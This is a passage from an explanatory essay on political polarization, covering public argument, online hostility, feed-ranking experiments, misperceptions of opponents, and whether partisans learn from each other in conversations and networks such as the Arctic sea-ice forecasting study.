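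They say much less about how to do this. According to Connor and colleagues, they point to self-affirmation, in which people reflect on things they value about themselves so that unwelcome evidence feels less threatening. Connor and colleagues are sceptical because psychologists first developed these exercises to counter stereotype threat, an effect that has not replicated well. They would rather encourage people to take pride in being accurate, so that careless reasoning would threaten their identity. Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet.

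The failed replications suggest that education could be more useful than Kahan allows. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, more numerate people were better at reading tables whether or not they liked the result. Teaching numeracy might therefore lead both sides to misread evidence less often, though the experiment doesn't prove this, and a partisan gap would probably remain.

If the main problem is different prior beliefs, people need time and more evidence from sources they trust, because a single surprising table should not change a well-informed person's mind very much. Teachers could also show people how to separate what a study found from whether they believe it, so that they can report an unwelcome result without feeling that they have conceded the argument. If the problem is that people answer surveys to cheer for their side, the remedy is better surveys, which could show people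 that their opponents believe fewer absurd things than the headlines suggest.

If Dorst is right, making evidence less ambiguous should help, especially where people are unlikely to examine it closely. One of Ballarini and Sloman's results fits this, although their sample was very small. When they made people consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation even when it contradicted their beliefs. Once someone has shown you the word "frail", you can see that it fits. Dan could help Ruth in the same way by pointing out a flaw in a study she likes. She would not need to trust him much, because she could check the flaw for herself.

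## Why does arguing in public reward hostility?

If Dan points out a flaw in a study that Ruth likes, she loses little by admitting in private that he is right. Admitting it in front of her allies is a defeat, even though she learns just as much from his point. Her allies may think her disloyal, and Dan's allies may quote her for years.

An audience also makes it harder for Dan to find out what Ruth thinks. Suppose his arguments persuade her half the time. In private she always admits it, so if she holds her ground, he knows that his argument failed. In public she admits it only one time in ten. Out of 100 public arguments, he persuades her in 50 but she admits it in only 5. She holds her ground in the other 95, including 45 in which he persuaded her. When she holds her ground, the chance that he persuaded her is 45 / 95, or about 47%, which is so close to the original 50% that he and the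 audience learn almost nothing.

Majorities of American voters in both parties preferred a politician who sticks to their positions over one who compromises, according to a Pew survey cited in *Why our partisan identities mean we are talking past each other* (Strickler, 2018).

### Arguments as soldiers

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes political debate with the phrase "Arguments are soldiers." Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else seems like helping the enemy. Yudkowsky thinks that even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can lose the habit when an issue has party positions. He traces this to our evolutionary past, when he says losing a political argument could get a person killed. He offers no evidence for that history, but his description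 of how people argue could be accurate even if the history is wrong.

Yudkowsky's advice is narrower than his title suggests. He asks people not to use current politics to illustrate a point about something else. His example is a standard artificial intelligence puzzle in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. A Republican student may stop thinking about the logic and wonder whether the course is meant for people like them. He recommends using an example about Louis XVI instead.

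Readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his writing, turned this advice into a general reluctance to discuss politics. Thomblake (2012), in *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer*, objected that Yudkowsky had never proposed a ban. The comments on that post contain a better objection, that treating arguments as soldiers can be sensible. Suppose a crowd is about to throw heretics to the lions, and some people wonder whether a flight of birds was an omen against it. Someone who thinks omens are nonsense could say so, or could agree and say that eagles are known to bring urgent messages. The second reply is more likely to save the heretics.

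Another commenter accepted this but warned that people who defend their allies' false claims for tactical reasons may come to believe them. Both points seem right. The lie about eagles helps the heretics today, but it also gives everyone in the crowd slightly more reason to trust omens. When both parties argue this way for decades, voters have little reason to trust either side's arguments.

The same thread contains a simpler explanation for why public debates stop making progress. People in a classroom who agree on one point use it to work on the next, but people in a political debate drop the point and move on to whatever they disagree about most. If Ruth and Dan debated voter ID, they might spend seconds on free ID cards, because they both like the idea, and an hour on each other's motives.

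*Politics is hard mode* (2014) proposes its title as a replacement for the slogan, partly because telling people that politics has killed their minds insults them and tends to make an argument worse. It quotes Miri Mogilevsky, who says that people take sides outside politics too, as psychologists did when some of their best-known studies failed to replicate. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that "hard mode" sounds like an invitation. Unlike a driver who shuts his eyes and hits a tree, someone who argues badly about politics can go a lifetime without noticing, believing that everybody else is wrong.

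Strickler's experiments partly fit the soldier comparison. He asked people what they thought about immigration, then showed them a short argument for the opposite view, which he attributed at random to their own party, the other party or nobody in particular. People whose party was an important part of their identity called the argument "not at all reasonable" more often when it came from the other party, and less often when it came from their own. Neither people with a weaker party identity nor those attached to their party mainly because of its policies showed this bias consistently. But nobody was watching the participants, so an audience cannot be the whole cause of the bias.

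### Showing off to your own side

People can also use a public argument to improve their standing among allies. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call one version of this "moral grandstanding". In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), they define it as contributing to a public moral discussion largely to convince others that one is morally respectable.

Tosi and Warmke's "Moral Grandstanding" describes several ways people use moral talk to impress others. People "pile on" by repeating a criticism others have already made, to be seen on the right side. They "ramp up" by making a stronger claim than the last speaker. If one opponent of a voter ID law calls it unfair, the next may call it racist, and a third may say that only a racist could support it. Each speaker appears more committed than the one before, and anyone who goes back to "unfair" now looks half-hearted. The group can end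 up with a claim that none of its members would have made alone.

Grandstanding is hard to identify because it depends on the speaker's motive. A person who calls a law racist may be showing off, sincere, or both, and the claim may be true regardless. Accusing someone of grandstanding is also an easy way to avoid answering their argument, and Tosi and Warmke discourage such accusations. Their account is most useful for helping people question their own reasons for speaking.

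### Who turns up to argue

An audience can make ordinary people behave worse, but a political topic can also spoil a discussion by attracting different people. *Political topics attract participants inclined to use the norms of mainstream political debate* (2015), another LessWrong post, makes this argument about online forums. Many people enjoy a political fight and already argue combatively elsewhere. When a forum starts to discuss politics, these people join and bring their habits, even though the regular members might have handled the topic well on their own.

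A small number of combative newcomers can drive all the courteous members out of a forum. Suppose a forum has 90 courteous members and 10 combative ones. Of the courteous members, 30 will leave if more than 15% of the forum is combative, another 30 if more than 20% is, and the last 30 if more than 30% is. Nobody leaves at 10%, or when five combative newcomers raise the share to 14%. But ten newcomers would raise it to 18%, so the first 30 members would leave. That would raise the share to 25%, so the next 30 would leave, which would raise it to 40%, and the last 30 would leave.

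The post gives no data. One commenter asked for evidence beyond intuition, and another had noticed no such influx on LessWrong. The author agreed that the forum did not have the problem at the time, and said the post was meant to explain why people might keep politics out of a forum without doubting its members' ability to reason.

Many people believe that the internet makes people more hostile because they cannot see the faces of those they insult. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested this idea in eight studies with 8,434 participants in total. They considered three possible reasons why online discussions seem so hostile: being online changes how people behave, it attracts more hostile people, or it distorts how people perceive the discussion.

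They found little support for any of these beyond a limited selection effect. People who were hostile online were just as hostile face to face. They wanted status and were drawn to politics, which supports the forum post's claim about political topics. Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls* says they crave recognition and become aggressive to avoid losing a discussion. Bor and Petersen offer initial evidence that online debate feels worse partly because more people can see this hostility, which might offend six people at a family dinner but thousands online.

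*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 15,202 people in 30 countries. People who were one standard deviation more hostile in face-to-face discussions were, on average, 0.77 standard deviations more hostile online, and the link was strong in every country. People who would take great risks for money, power or prestige were also more hostile online in every country, but this link was weaker (0.32).

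Bor and colleagues were surprised to find no relationship between hostility and affective polarization. Someone can dislike the other party intensely and stay polite, or care little about parties and enjoy humiliating people. If this finding holds up, making people warmer towards their political opponents might do little to improve online debate.

The hostility people encounter also varies widely between countries, even though many of them have the same large platforms. People in most of Western Europe reported less than one incident a month, while Turks reported two or three. Hostility was more common in less democratic and more unequal countries, and the United States was near the middle. Technology alone is therefore unlikely to explain these differences. Events also matter. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that offline political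 events drove all the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year.

A weakness of all this evidence is that nobody was randomly assigned to spend years online. Bor and colleagues also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and they acknowledge that some people may have been radicalized online before they became hostile offline.

### A loud minority

The most hostile users also reach more people. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) draws on over 9 million posts written by members of an American survey panel between 2019 and 2021. Hostile users tended to be interested in, knowledgeable about and active in politics. They also posted more often and had more friends and followers than other users.

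Part of the link between political interest and hostility comes from how the study measured hostility. It scored each post by how close the words were to both "political" and "hate", then averaged each person's scores. Someone who posts only about politics can therefore look more hostile than an equally rude person who posts mostly about football. But most of the link appears to be real, because it fell only from 0.31 to 0.24 when the study used a general measure of toxic language instead.

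A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort what people see. Suppose 10 out of 100 users are hostile. If each posts five times as often as other users, they write 50 of every 140 posts, or 36%. If each also has twice as many followers, the hostile 10% account for 100 of every 190 views, or 53%.

### Why the most divisive cases spread

Users also choose what to pass on. In *The Toxoplasma of Rage* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that the most divisive cases often spread furthest, even when campaigners have much stronger ones. If a campaign against police violence publicises a killing that everyone condemns, people agree and move on. When the facts are disputed, one side condemns the killing, the other defends the officer, and each side's posts give the other something new to be angry about. Alexander compares this to the parasite Toxoplasma, which passes back and forth between cats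 and rats.

He adds that doubtful cases are better for showing loyalty. Anyone will condemn an obvious crime, so doing so is little evidence of a person's allegiance, but only a committed supporter will defend a weak accusation. As a result, each side comes to know the other by its worst arguments.

A case that divides readers evenly creates about five times as many opportunities for an argument as one where 95% of readers take the same side. The chance that two readers picked at random disagree is 50% with an even split, but only about 10% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) with a 95–5 split.

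Alexander's own readers behaved roughly as he would expect. In his reply to *Politics is hard mode*, he gave his blog's median page views for different kinds of post in 2014. Posts about charity and statistics got the fewest, those about politics about 3,000, those about race and gender about 8,000, and those he had labelled "things I will regret writing" about 16,000. But these figures come from one blog, and he may have written better when he was angry.

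Larger studies have linked the language of posts to how often they are shared. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues analysed about half a million tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje and colleagues studied 2.7 million posts by news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other party raised the odds of a share by 67%.

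Attempts to repeat the finding about moral and emotional words have had mixed results. Jason Burton and colleagues found that counting such words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z.

These studies also test only part of Alexander's argument. They show that hostile wording often goes with more sharing, but they do not compare disputed cases with clear ones. Brady and colleagues found that moral and emotional language spread more within each political camp than between the two. That fits preaching to allies better than Alexander's idea of a parasite that needs both sides. Alexander could reply that even if most retweets stay within one camp, anger can still spread between camps because people share an opponent's outrageous posts with their own friends.

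### What ranking adds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) raise another problem with studies of sharing. Angry posts may get more attention because people choose to follow angry accounts rather than because the platform promotes them. To separate these explanations, they recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on predictions of what the user would reply to, share or linger over. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

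| | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

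The algorithm therefore showed users more anger and hostility than they had chosen by following people. It also picked political tweets that users said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. A system that measures only what people look at will show them more of what draws their attention, even when they don't want to see it.

Letting users decide what they see only partly solves the problem. When Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each user said they wanted, it was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A timeline like this might be more pleasant to read, but users would learn even less from people who disagree with them. When a user wanted two tweets equally, choosing the less hostile one removed much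 of the hostility without hiding more of the other side. However, each timeline came from a pool of only about 20 tweets, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

### Experiments that change the feed

Showing people more of the other side may deepen, rather than reduce, any division that hostile feeds cause. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and media organisations on the other side. Republicans became noticeably more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but this could have been chance.

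The messages participants saw came largely from people who argue for the other side in public for a living, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when opponents talk in private. Other feed experiments have found the opposite effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* that field experiments with more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization.

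The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced thousands of users' usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization. Milli and colleagues point out that such tests cannot measure all of an algorithm's effects, because the algorithm also influences what people write. If politicians have learned that insults get attention, a user who switches to the newest posts will still see the insults.

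Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 Americans who used X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

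After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week, and most participants did not notice any change. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than the control group did (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1). Those who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both margins are wide. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects to about three years of the long-term change in affective polarization, but this comparison makes the effects seem large mainly because the yearly change is small. While scrolling,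 people who saw fewer hostile posts were also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier, but these differences had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

Users did not share or like significantly fewer posts when hostile posts appeared lower in their feeds, so a platform might lose little by demoting them. Piccardi and colleagues also found that people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. That counts against the idea that hostility itself attracts attention, at least on ordinary users' feeds.

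Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for the lack of effects on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted people's opinions to the right, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

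Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and that users began to follow conservative activists. Users who then switch to a chronological feed will still see posts from those accounts. We therefore cannot learn what would have happened without an algorithm by turning it off later.

This feed changed people's opinions, but neither switch affected how they felt about the other party. The change in opinion is not evidence of learning, especially when the feed contains less news. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings but did not test whether anyone had become better informed, and users could come to like each other more while remaining just as wrong about voter fraud.

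### Wrong ideas about opponents

People who mostly see their loudest opponents can easily mistake them for typical ones. In the earlier example, hostile users were 10% of the population but supplied 53% of what people read. A reader who took this as a fair sample would conclude that most of the other side was hostile. The simulated listeners who ignored how others had selected their evidence made the same mistake.

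Americans have very inaccurate ideas about each other's parties. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood report that people thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6%. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. Readers also overestimate the outrage behind individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when they wrote particular posts, then asked other people to judge how outraged the writers had been. The readers saw more outrage than the writers said they had felt.

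Some experiments suggest that telling people the truth about their opponents can help. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) told Americans how few of their opponents supported political violence. Participants' own support for violence then fell, and some of the effect remained about a month later.

Nicholas Dias, Sean Westwood and colleagues were much less hopeful in a later study in *PNAS Nexus* (2024). They conclude that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents does not effectively reduce problems such as support for breaking democratic rules. In the nine-country experiment, naming similarities with opponents had no effect on Americans either.

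One likely reason is that people's dislike does not depend on the mistaken figures. If Ruth learns that only 2% of Republicans are rich, she still disagrees with them about taxes, and she may not trust whoever gave her the number. She also hears the correction once, while she sees hostile Republicans in her feed every day. If Bor and colleagues are right that people who attack others online mostly want status, learning that their opponents are nicer than they thought gives them little reason to stop.

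## Do political opponents learn from each other when they talk?

On social media, people mostly see their loudest opponents, and they reply in front of an audience. Braghieri and colleagues largely removed both problems by arranging video conversations about policy facts. Some participants talked to a supporter of their own party, and others talked to a supporter of the opposing party.

How much Ruth learns from a conversation like this depends on how much her partner knows that she doesn't, and how much of it she takes in. Suppose she can't answer any of ten questions, while an ally knows four of the answers and Dan knows six. If she takes in 75% of what the ally tells her but only 40% of what Dan does, she learns three answers from the ally and 2.4 from Dan, even though Dan knows more of them.

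The numbers are invented, but Braghieri and colleagues found the same pattern. In the recordings, conversations across party lines were strikingly similar in content and tone to those within a party, which counts against the explanation that opponents had tenser conversations or avoided the subject. The obstacle to learning was that participants doubted their opponents' knowledge and kept doubting it.

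This is a failure of epistemic trust, and it can make people revise their beliefs too little. If Dan is right 80% of the time but Ruth thinks he is right only 60% of the time, his disagreement lowers her credence from 0.80 to 0.73 when it should lower it to 0.50.

The study's explanation became more specific over time. The 2024 version concluded that people tended to learn less from political opponents because they found it harder to extract knowledge from them. A seminar abstract from December 2025 added that the way knowledge was distributed between the parties could not explain the gap. The 2026 version found that opponents had more to teach, and used the recordings to identify distrust as the obstacle. Organisers could look for better-informed participants if opponents had little to teach each other, but this would not help much if the problem is distrust.

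In all versions, the conversations improved feelings more reliably than knowledge. Participants had preferred to talk to co-partisans, expecting conversations with opponents to be less informative and less pleasant. Tripodi, in *Reducing Polarisation and Building Understanding*, writes that they expected to learn slightly less from opponents and did. But they enjoyed these conversations as much as those with allies. The reduction in affective polarization was still there three months later in a survey designed to hide its connection with the experiment, so participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers. More emotionally engaged conversations produced larger reductions.

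People tend to prefer allies, but many are still willing to listen to opponents. In *Bridging America's Divide on Abortion, Guns, and Immigration*, Belot and Briscese offered 2,500 Americans recordings of other Americans explaining their views on these subjects. More than two-thirds were willing to listen to an opposing view, and about 10% said they had changed their views as a result. However, people are poor judges of whether they have changed their minds, and a new view about abortion can't be checked for accuracy the way a new estimate of a crime rate can.

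### Learning what opponents think

Conversation can also teach people what their opponents believe, which requires less trust. Ruth may doubt everything Dan says about the climate but still accept that he knows his own opinions.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether people learn about their political opponents by talking to a chatbot that imitates one. Five hundred participants estimated the other party's attitudes on six environmental questions, then spent ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of that party. The researchers told participants to find out how the other side thinks. Afterwards, participants' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved much more than Republicans. Participants also rated the other party's supporters 4.3 degrees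 warmer.

These figures compare the same people before and after the conversation, so some of the change could come from answering the questions twice. The chatbot may also have been a better source than a real opponent. A Republican can report only their own views, and if those are unusual, they would mislead a Democrat who took them as typical. But it would be easy to give two people the same instruction to learn about the other side rather than debate it.

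### Reading a graph of Arctic sea ice

In 2013, NASA released a graph of Arctic sea ice that many people misread. Scientific American's *Harnessing the Power of "Collective Intelligence" to Change Beliefs about Global Warming* describes a line that zigzags downwards from 1979 to 2013 but ends with an upturn. People who give too much weight to the last point conclude that the ice is recovering. Annenberg School for Communication's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* reports that conservatives were especially likely to make this mistake.

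*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) used the graph to test whether liberals and conservatives could correct each other. The study recruited 2,400 people online, half liberal and half conservative, and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. Everyone answered three times, with a minute for each answer. Participants could earn up to $2.50 and knew that more accurate answers paid more, but they didn't know that the correct answer came from NASA.

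In the control groups, people answered alone. Everyone else joined a network of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average answer of four "neighbours" before revising their own. One kind of network showed only the average, another also showed the Democratic and Republican party logos beneath it, and the third showed each neighbour's username and political ideology.

Guilbeault and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was below the last point on the graph. About 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals were correct at the first attempt. Among people who answered alone, conservatives improved by only 3 percentage points and liberals by 5. In the mixed networks without political labels, 88% of conservatives were correct by the third answer, liberals improved too, and the gap between the two sides largely disappeared. In the networks with logos or visible ideologies,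 people learned less and the gap persisted.

The logos did not show who had given which answer, so distrust of particular people cannot easily explain the logos' effect. The logos may have reminded participants that the question was political. If so, identity-protective cognition fits the result better than simulations in which agents discount individual sources. Guilbeault and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which psychological process was responsible.

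The harm done by labels also depends on how one measures learning. Guilbeault and colleagues calculated how far each forecast was from the figure based on NASA's projections, 4.04 million square kilometres. The average error fell by these amounts, in millions of square kilometres:

| What participants saw | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else's answers | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Neighbours' average | 0.57 | 0.26 |
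| Neighbours' average and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Neighbours' average and their ideologies | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Conservatives improved by almost exactly the same amount in all three kinds of mixed network. Guilbeault and colleagues emphasise that conservatives did significantly better than the control groups only when there were no labels, but the nearly identical results with labels only just missed significance. Liberals improved more with labels than without, although one unusual group lowers the figure for the networks without labels.

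Both measures can be right. If the graph ends at 5.4, a conservative who lowers her forecast from 5.7 to 5.1 and one who lowers his from 6.7 to 6.1 have both cut their error by 0.6, but only the first has switched from predicting growth to predicting decline. Labels seem to have made conservatives less likely to stop predicting growth, without reducing the average change in their forecasts.

In a further test with 677 people, Guilbeault and colleagues showed each participant the same four answers from automated accounts, two above the end of the graph and two below it. Some participants saw the high answers labelled as conservative and the low ones as liberal. Conservatives improved significantly only without the labels. Liberals improved with or without them, perhaps because the correct answers were labelled as liberal.

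The experiment also used only one question, and Guilbeault and colleagues could not identify any long-term effect on participants' beliefs about climate change. Participants could improve their estimates by copying their neighbours' numbers, without working out why the ice is shrinking.

### Do people discount their opponents or reject them?

Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, take the sea-ice experiment as the starting point for a model of hostility between groups. People in the model move towards the opinions of their own group and away from those of the other group, and they may also follow a news source. In a simplified form,

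new opinion = a × own group's opinion − b × other group's opinion + w × news source

where a, b and w add up to 1.

Suppose a policy cuts crime by 10%, and both groups have a news source that reports this accurately. If a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and w is 0.3, both groups end up believing the policy cuts crime by about 4.3%, since 0.5 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.3 + 0.3 × 10 is about 4.3. If they gave the other group's opinion the same weight but moved towards it, both would end up at 10%. Hostility stops both groups from learning the true figure, even though they hear it constantly and, in this case, agree with each other.

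If the news sources are biased in opposite directions, hostility also drives the groups apart. In this example, with one source reporting 12% and the other 8%, the groups end up 4 points apart, compared with 1.7 points if they moved towards each other. Della Lena and colleagues conclude that an information campaign that reaches only one group can backfire, because that group moves closer to the truth while the other moves away from it.

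A weakness of the model is that it gives zero a special role. In the model, someone who moves away from the opinion that crime fell by 10% moves towards the opinion that it rose by 10%. This fairly describes someone who wants to contradict an opponent about whether a policy works, but it makes little sense when the opinion is about the amount of Arctic ice, which cannot be negative.

In the sea-ice study, both sides became more accurate on average even when they could see their neighbours' ideologies, so the results don't show people rejecting their opponents' answers in this way either. The model fits Bail's Twitter experiment better, but the messages that made Republicans more conservative in that experiment came mostly from professional partisans, whereas the sea-ice forecasts came from people with no reason to mislead anyone.

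### Can people learn from their own side?

If mixing parties improves accuracy, groups from a single party might become less accurate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" predicts that like-minded people become more extreme in their view after discussing it, because they hear mostly arguments for it and don't want to seem less committed than the rest. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop found that discussion made groups of prejudiced students more prejudiced and groups of less prejudiced students less so.

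In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested the prediction by asking groups made up only of Republicans or only of Democrats about political facts, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of others in their group, and earned more for accurate answers. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual answers became 35% more accurate. Republicans' and Democrats' answers also became more alike, although the two parties never communicated.

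An example shows why this contradicts the prediction. Five Republicans estimate a number that is really 200. Their guesses are 210, 220, 230, 280 and 310, which average 250. If everyone moves halfway to the average, their guesses become more alike, but the average stays at 250. Whether it gets closer to 200 depends on who moves most.

*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) explains the worry about partisan groups as a concern that the most biased people are also the least willing to revise. In a group of five Republicans whose guesses average 250, if the two highest guessers refuse to move and the other three move halfway to the average, the average rises to 259. If instead the three most accurate people keep their guesses and the two highest guessers move halfway, it falls to 241. If five Democrats whose guesses were too low by the same amounts revised in this second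 way, their average would rise from 150 to 159, and the gap between the parties would shrink from 100 to 82 without the two groups talking to each other.

Becker and colleagues' groups behaved more like the second case. This does not refute every form of the law, which is mainly about what happens when people exchange arguments. The participants saw only numbers, and they gained nothing by appearing more loyal than the rest. Becker stresses that they were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently.

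Guilbeault and colleagues' sea-ice experiment is compatible with this result, although they report no significant improvement among conservatives in single-ideology networks. They ran five networks of liberals and five of conservatives, and the share of those conservatives who got the direction right rose from 59% to 71%. Five networks are too few to establish such a gain. Even if every network had improved, five results in the same direction happen by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to pass the usual significance test. The clearer finding is that conservatives did better in mixed networks, where 88% were right by the end.

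What people exchange also matters. In Stein and colleagues' simulations, like-minded agents misled each other most when they could share a lot of selected evidence, and much less when they could share only a little. Becker and colleagues' groups became more accurate, but they exchanged very little, so the result does not show that people in a partisan forum full of carefully chosen articles would also become more accurate.

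Even on numerical questions, communication does not always make estimates more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of communication depends on both how the first guesses are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network. When guesses scatter evenly around the truth, their average is already good, and a dominant member can only pull it towards their own error. But if a few guesses are wildly high, the average is poor, and a dominant member with an ordinary guess may improve it. Guilbeault and colleagues avoided dominant members by giving everyone the same number of neighbours, whereas real political networks contain party leaders and commentators who have millions of followers and were not chosen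 for their accuracy.

### Whom people ask for advice

In the network experiments, people saw whatever answers the researchers showed them, but outside the laboratory they usually choose whom to ask. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) studied this choice in *Epistemic spillovers*, using a task unrelated to politics in which people decided whether a coloured shape was a "blap".

Participants first alternated between classifying shapes and saying whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four sources, which they believed were earlier participants but were computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance. Participants then classified 120 new shapes. Each time, they chose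 which of two sources to consult and could change their answer afterwards. They expected a bonus for doing well.

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 97 people and then 101. Each cell gives the first result followed by the second:

| Source | How often people chose it | Rated skill with shapes (0–100) | How often people changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
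| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

Choosing among four sources, people favoured accurate ones, but also like-minded ones. In both experiments, they rated the like-minded source that was guessing as more skilled than the opposed source that was usually right. A statistical analysis suggested that this misjudgement explained part of the preference for like-minded sources and all of their extra influence.

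The most quoted result, that people would rather consult a like-minded guesser than an accurate opponent, is less certain. The rates were 30% and 24% in the first experiment and 27% and 23% in the second, and only the first difference was statistically significant. After consulting the accurate opponent, people changed their answers at least as often as they did after consulting the like-minded guesser. They had noticed some of the opponent's skill, but they didn't consult the opponent as often as that skill warranted.

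The design may also have made politics easier to notice than accuracy. Participants saw each source judge only 20 shapes and 20 political statements. An accurate source got about 16 shapes right and a guessing one about 10, while a like-minded source agreed with the participant on about 16 statements and an opposed one on about 4. Marks and colleagues also excluded people who could not reliably tell which sources were more similar to them, 57 in the first experiment and 85 in the second, but did not apply a similar test for accuracy. The results therefore describe people who noticed the sources' politics, and the effect could be smaller in the general public.

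A kinder interpretation is that people follow a rule that usually works. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* presents a model in which learning from similar people can work in a diverse population, where copying the most successful people can fail. A farmer on poor soil, for instance, may learn more from a neighbour than from a richer farmer in another valley. This could explain the habit, but it does not justify it here, because whether a shape is a blap does not depend on who is looking at it.

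An earlier experiment described by Marks and colleagues suggests how distrust can persist despite good evidence. Participants judged financial assets and watched someone else do the same. They gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgements they agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgements they disagreed with. If Ruth judges Dan this way, she will give him little credit on the questions where he could teach her something. This may be why participants in the video conversations kept doubting opponents who knew things they did not.

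### Numbers, names and money

People exchanged numerical estimates in the experiments that found the most learning, and talked in the one where distrust got in the way. An estimate is easy to use because a person can adjust their own estimate part of the way towards it without deciding whether the person who gave it is well informed. In conversation, Ruth has to judge Dan's claims one at a time, and her opinion of him can affect each judgement. But Dan can also give her a reason that she can check for herself, which he could not do with a number alone. No experiment described here compared the two methods with the same people and questions, so other differences in design could explain some of the difference in learning.

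People can also exchange more or less detailed judgments. *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), a follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues, asked networks of people to judge whether news stories were true. Some saw their peers' yes-or-no answers, and others saw their peers' estimates of the probability that each story was true. People who started out wrong were more likely to correct themselves when they saw probabilities. Partisan differences also shrank when people exchanged probabilities, but remained entrenched when they exchanged yes-or-no answers.

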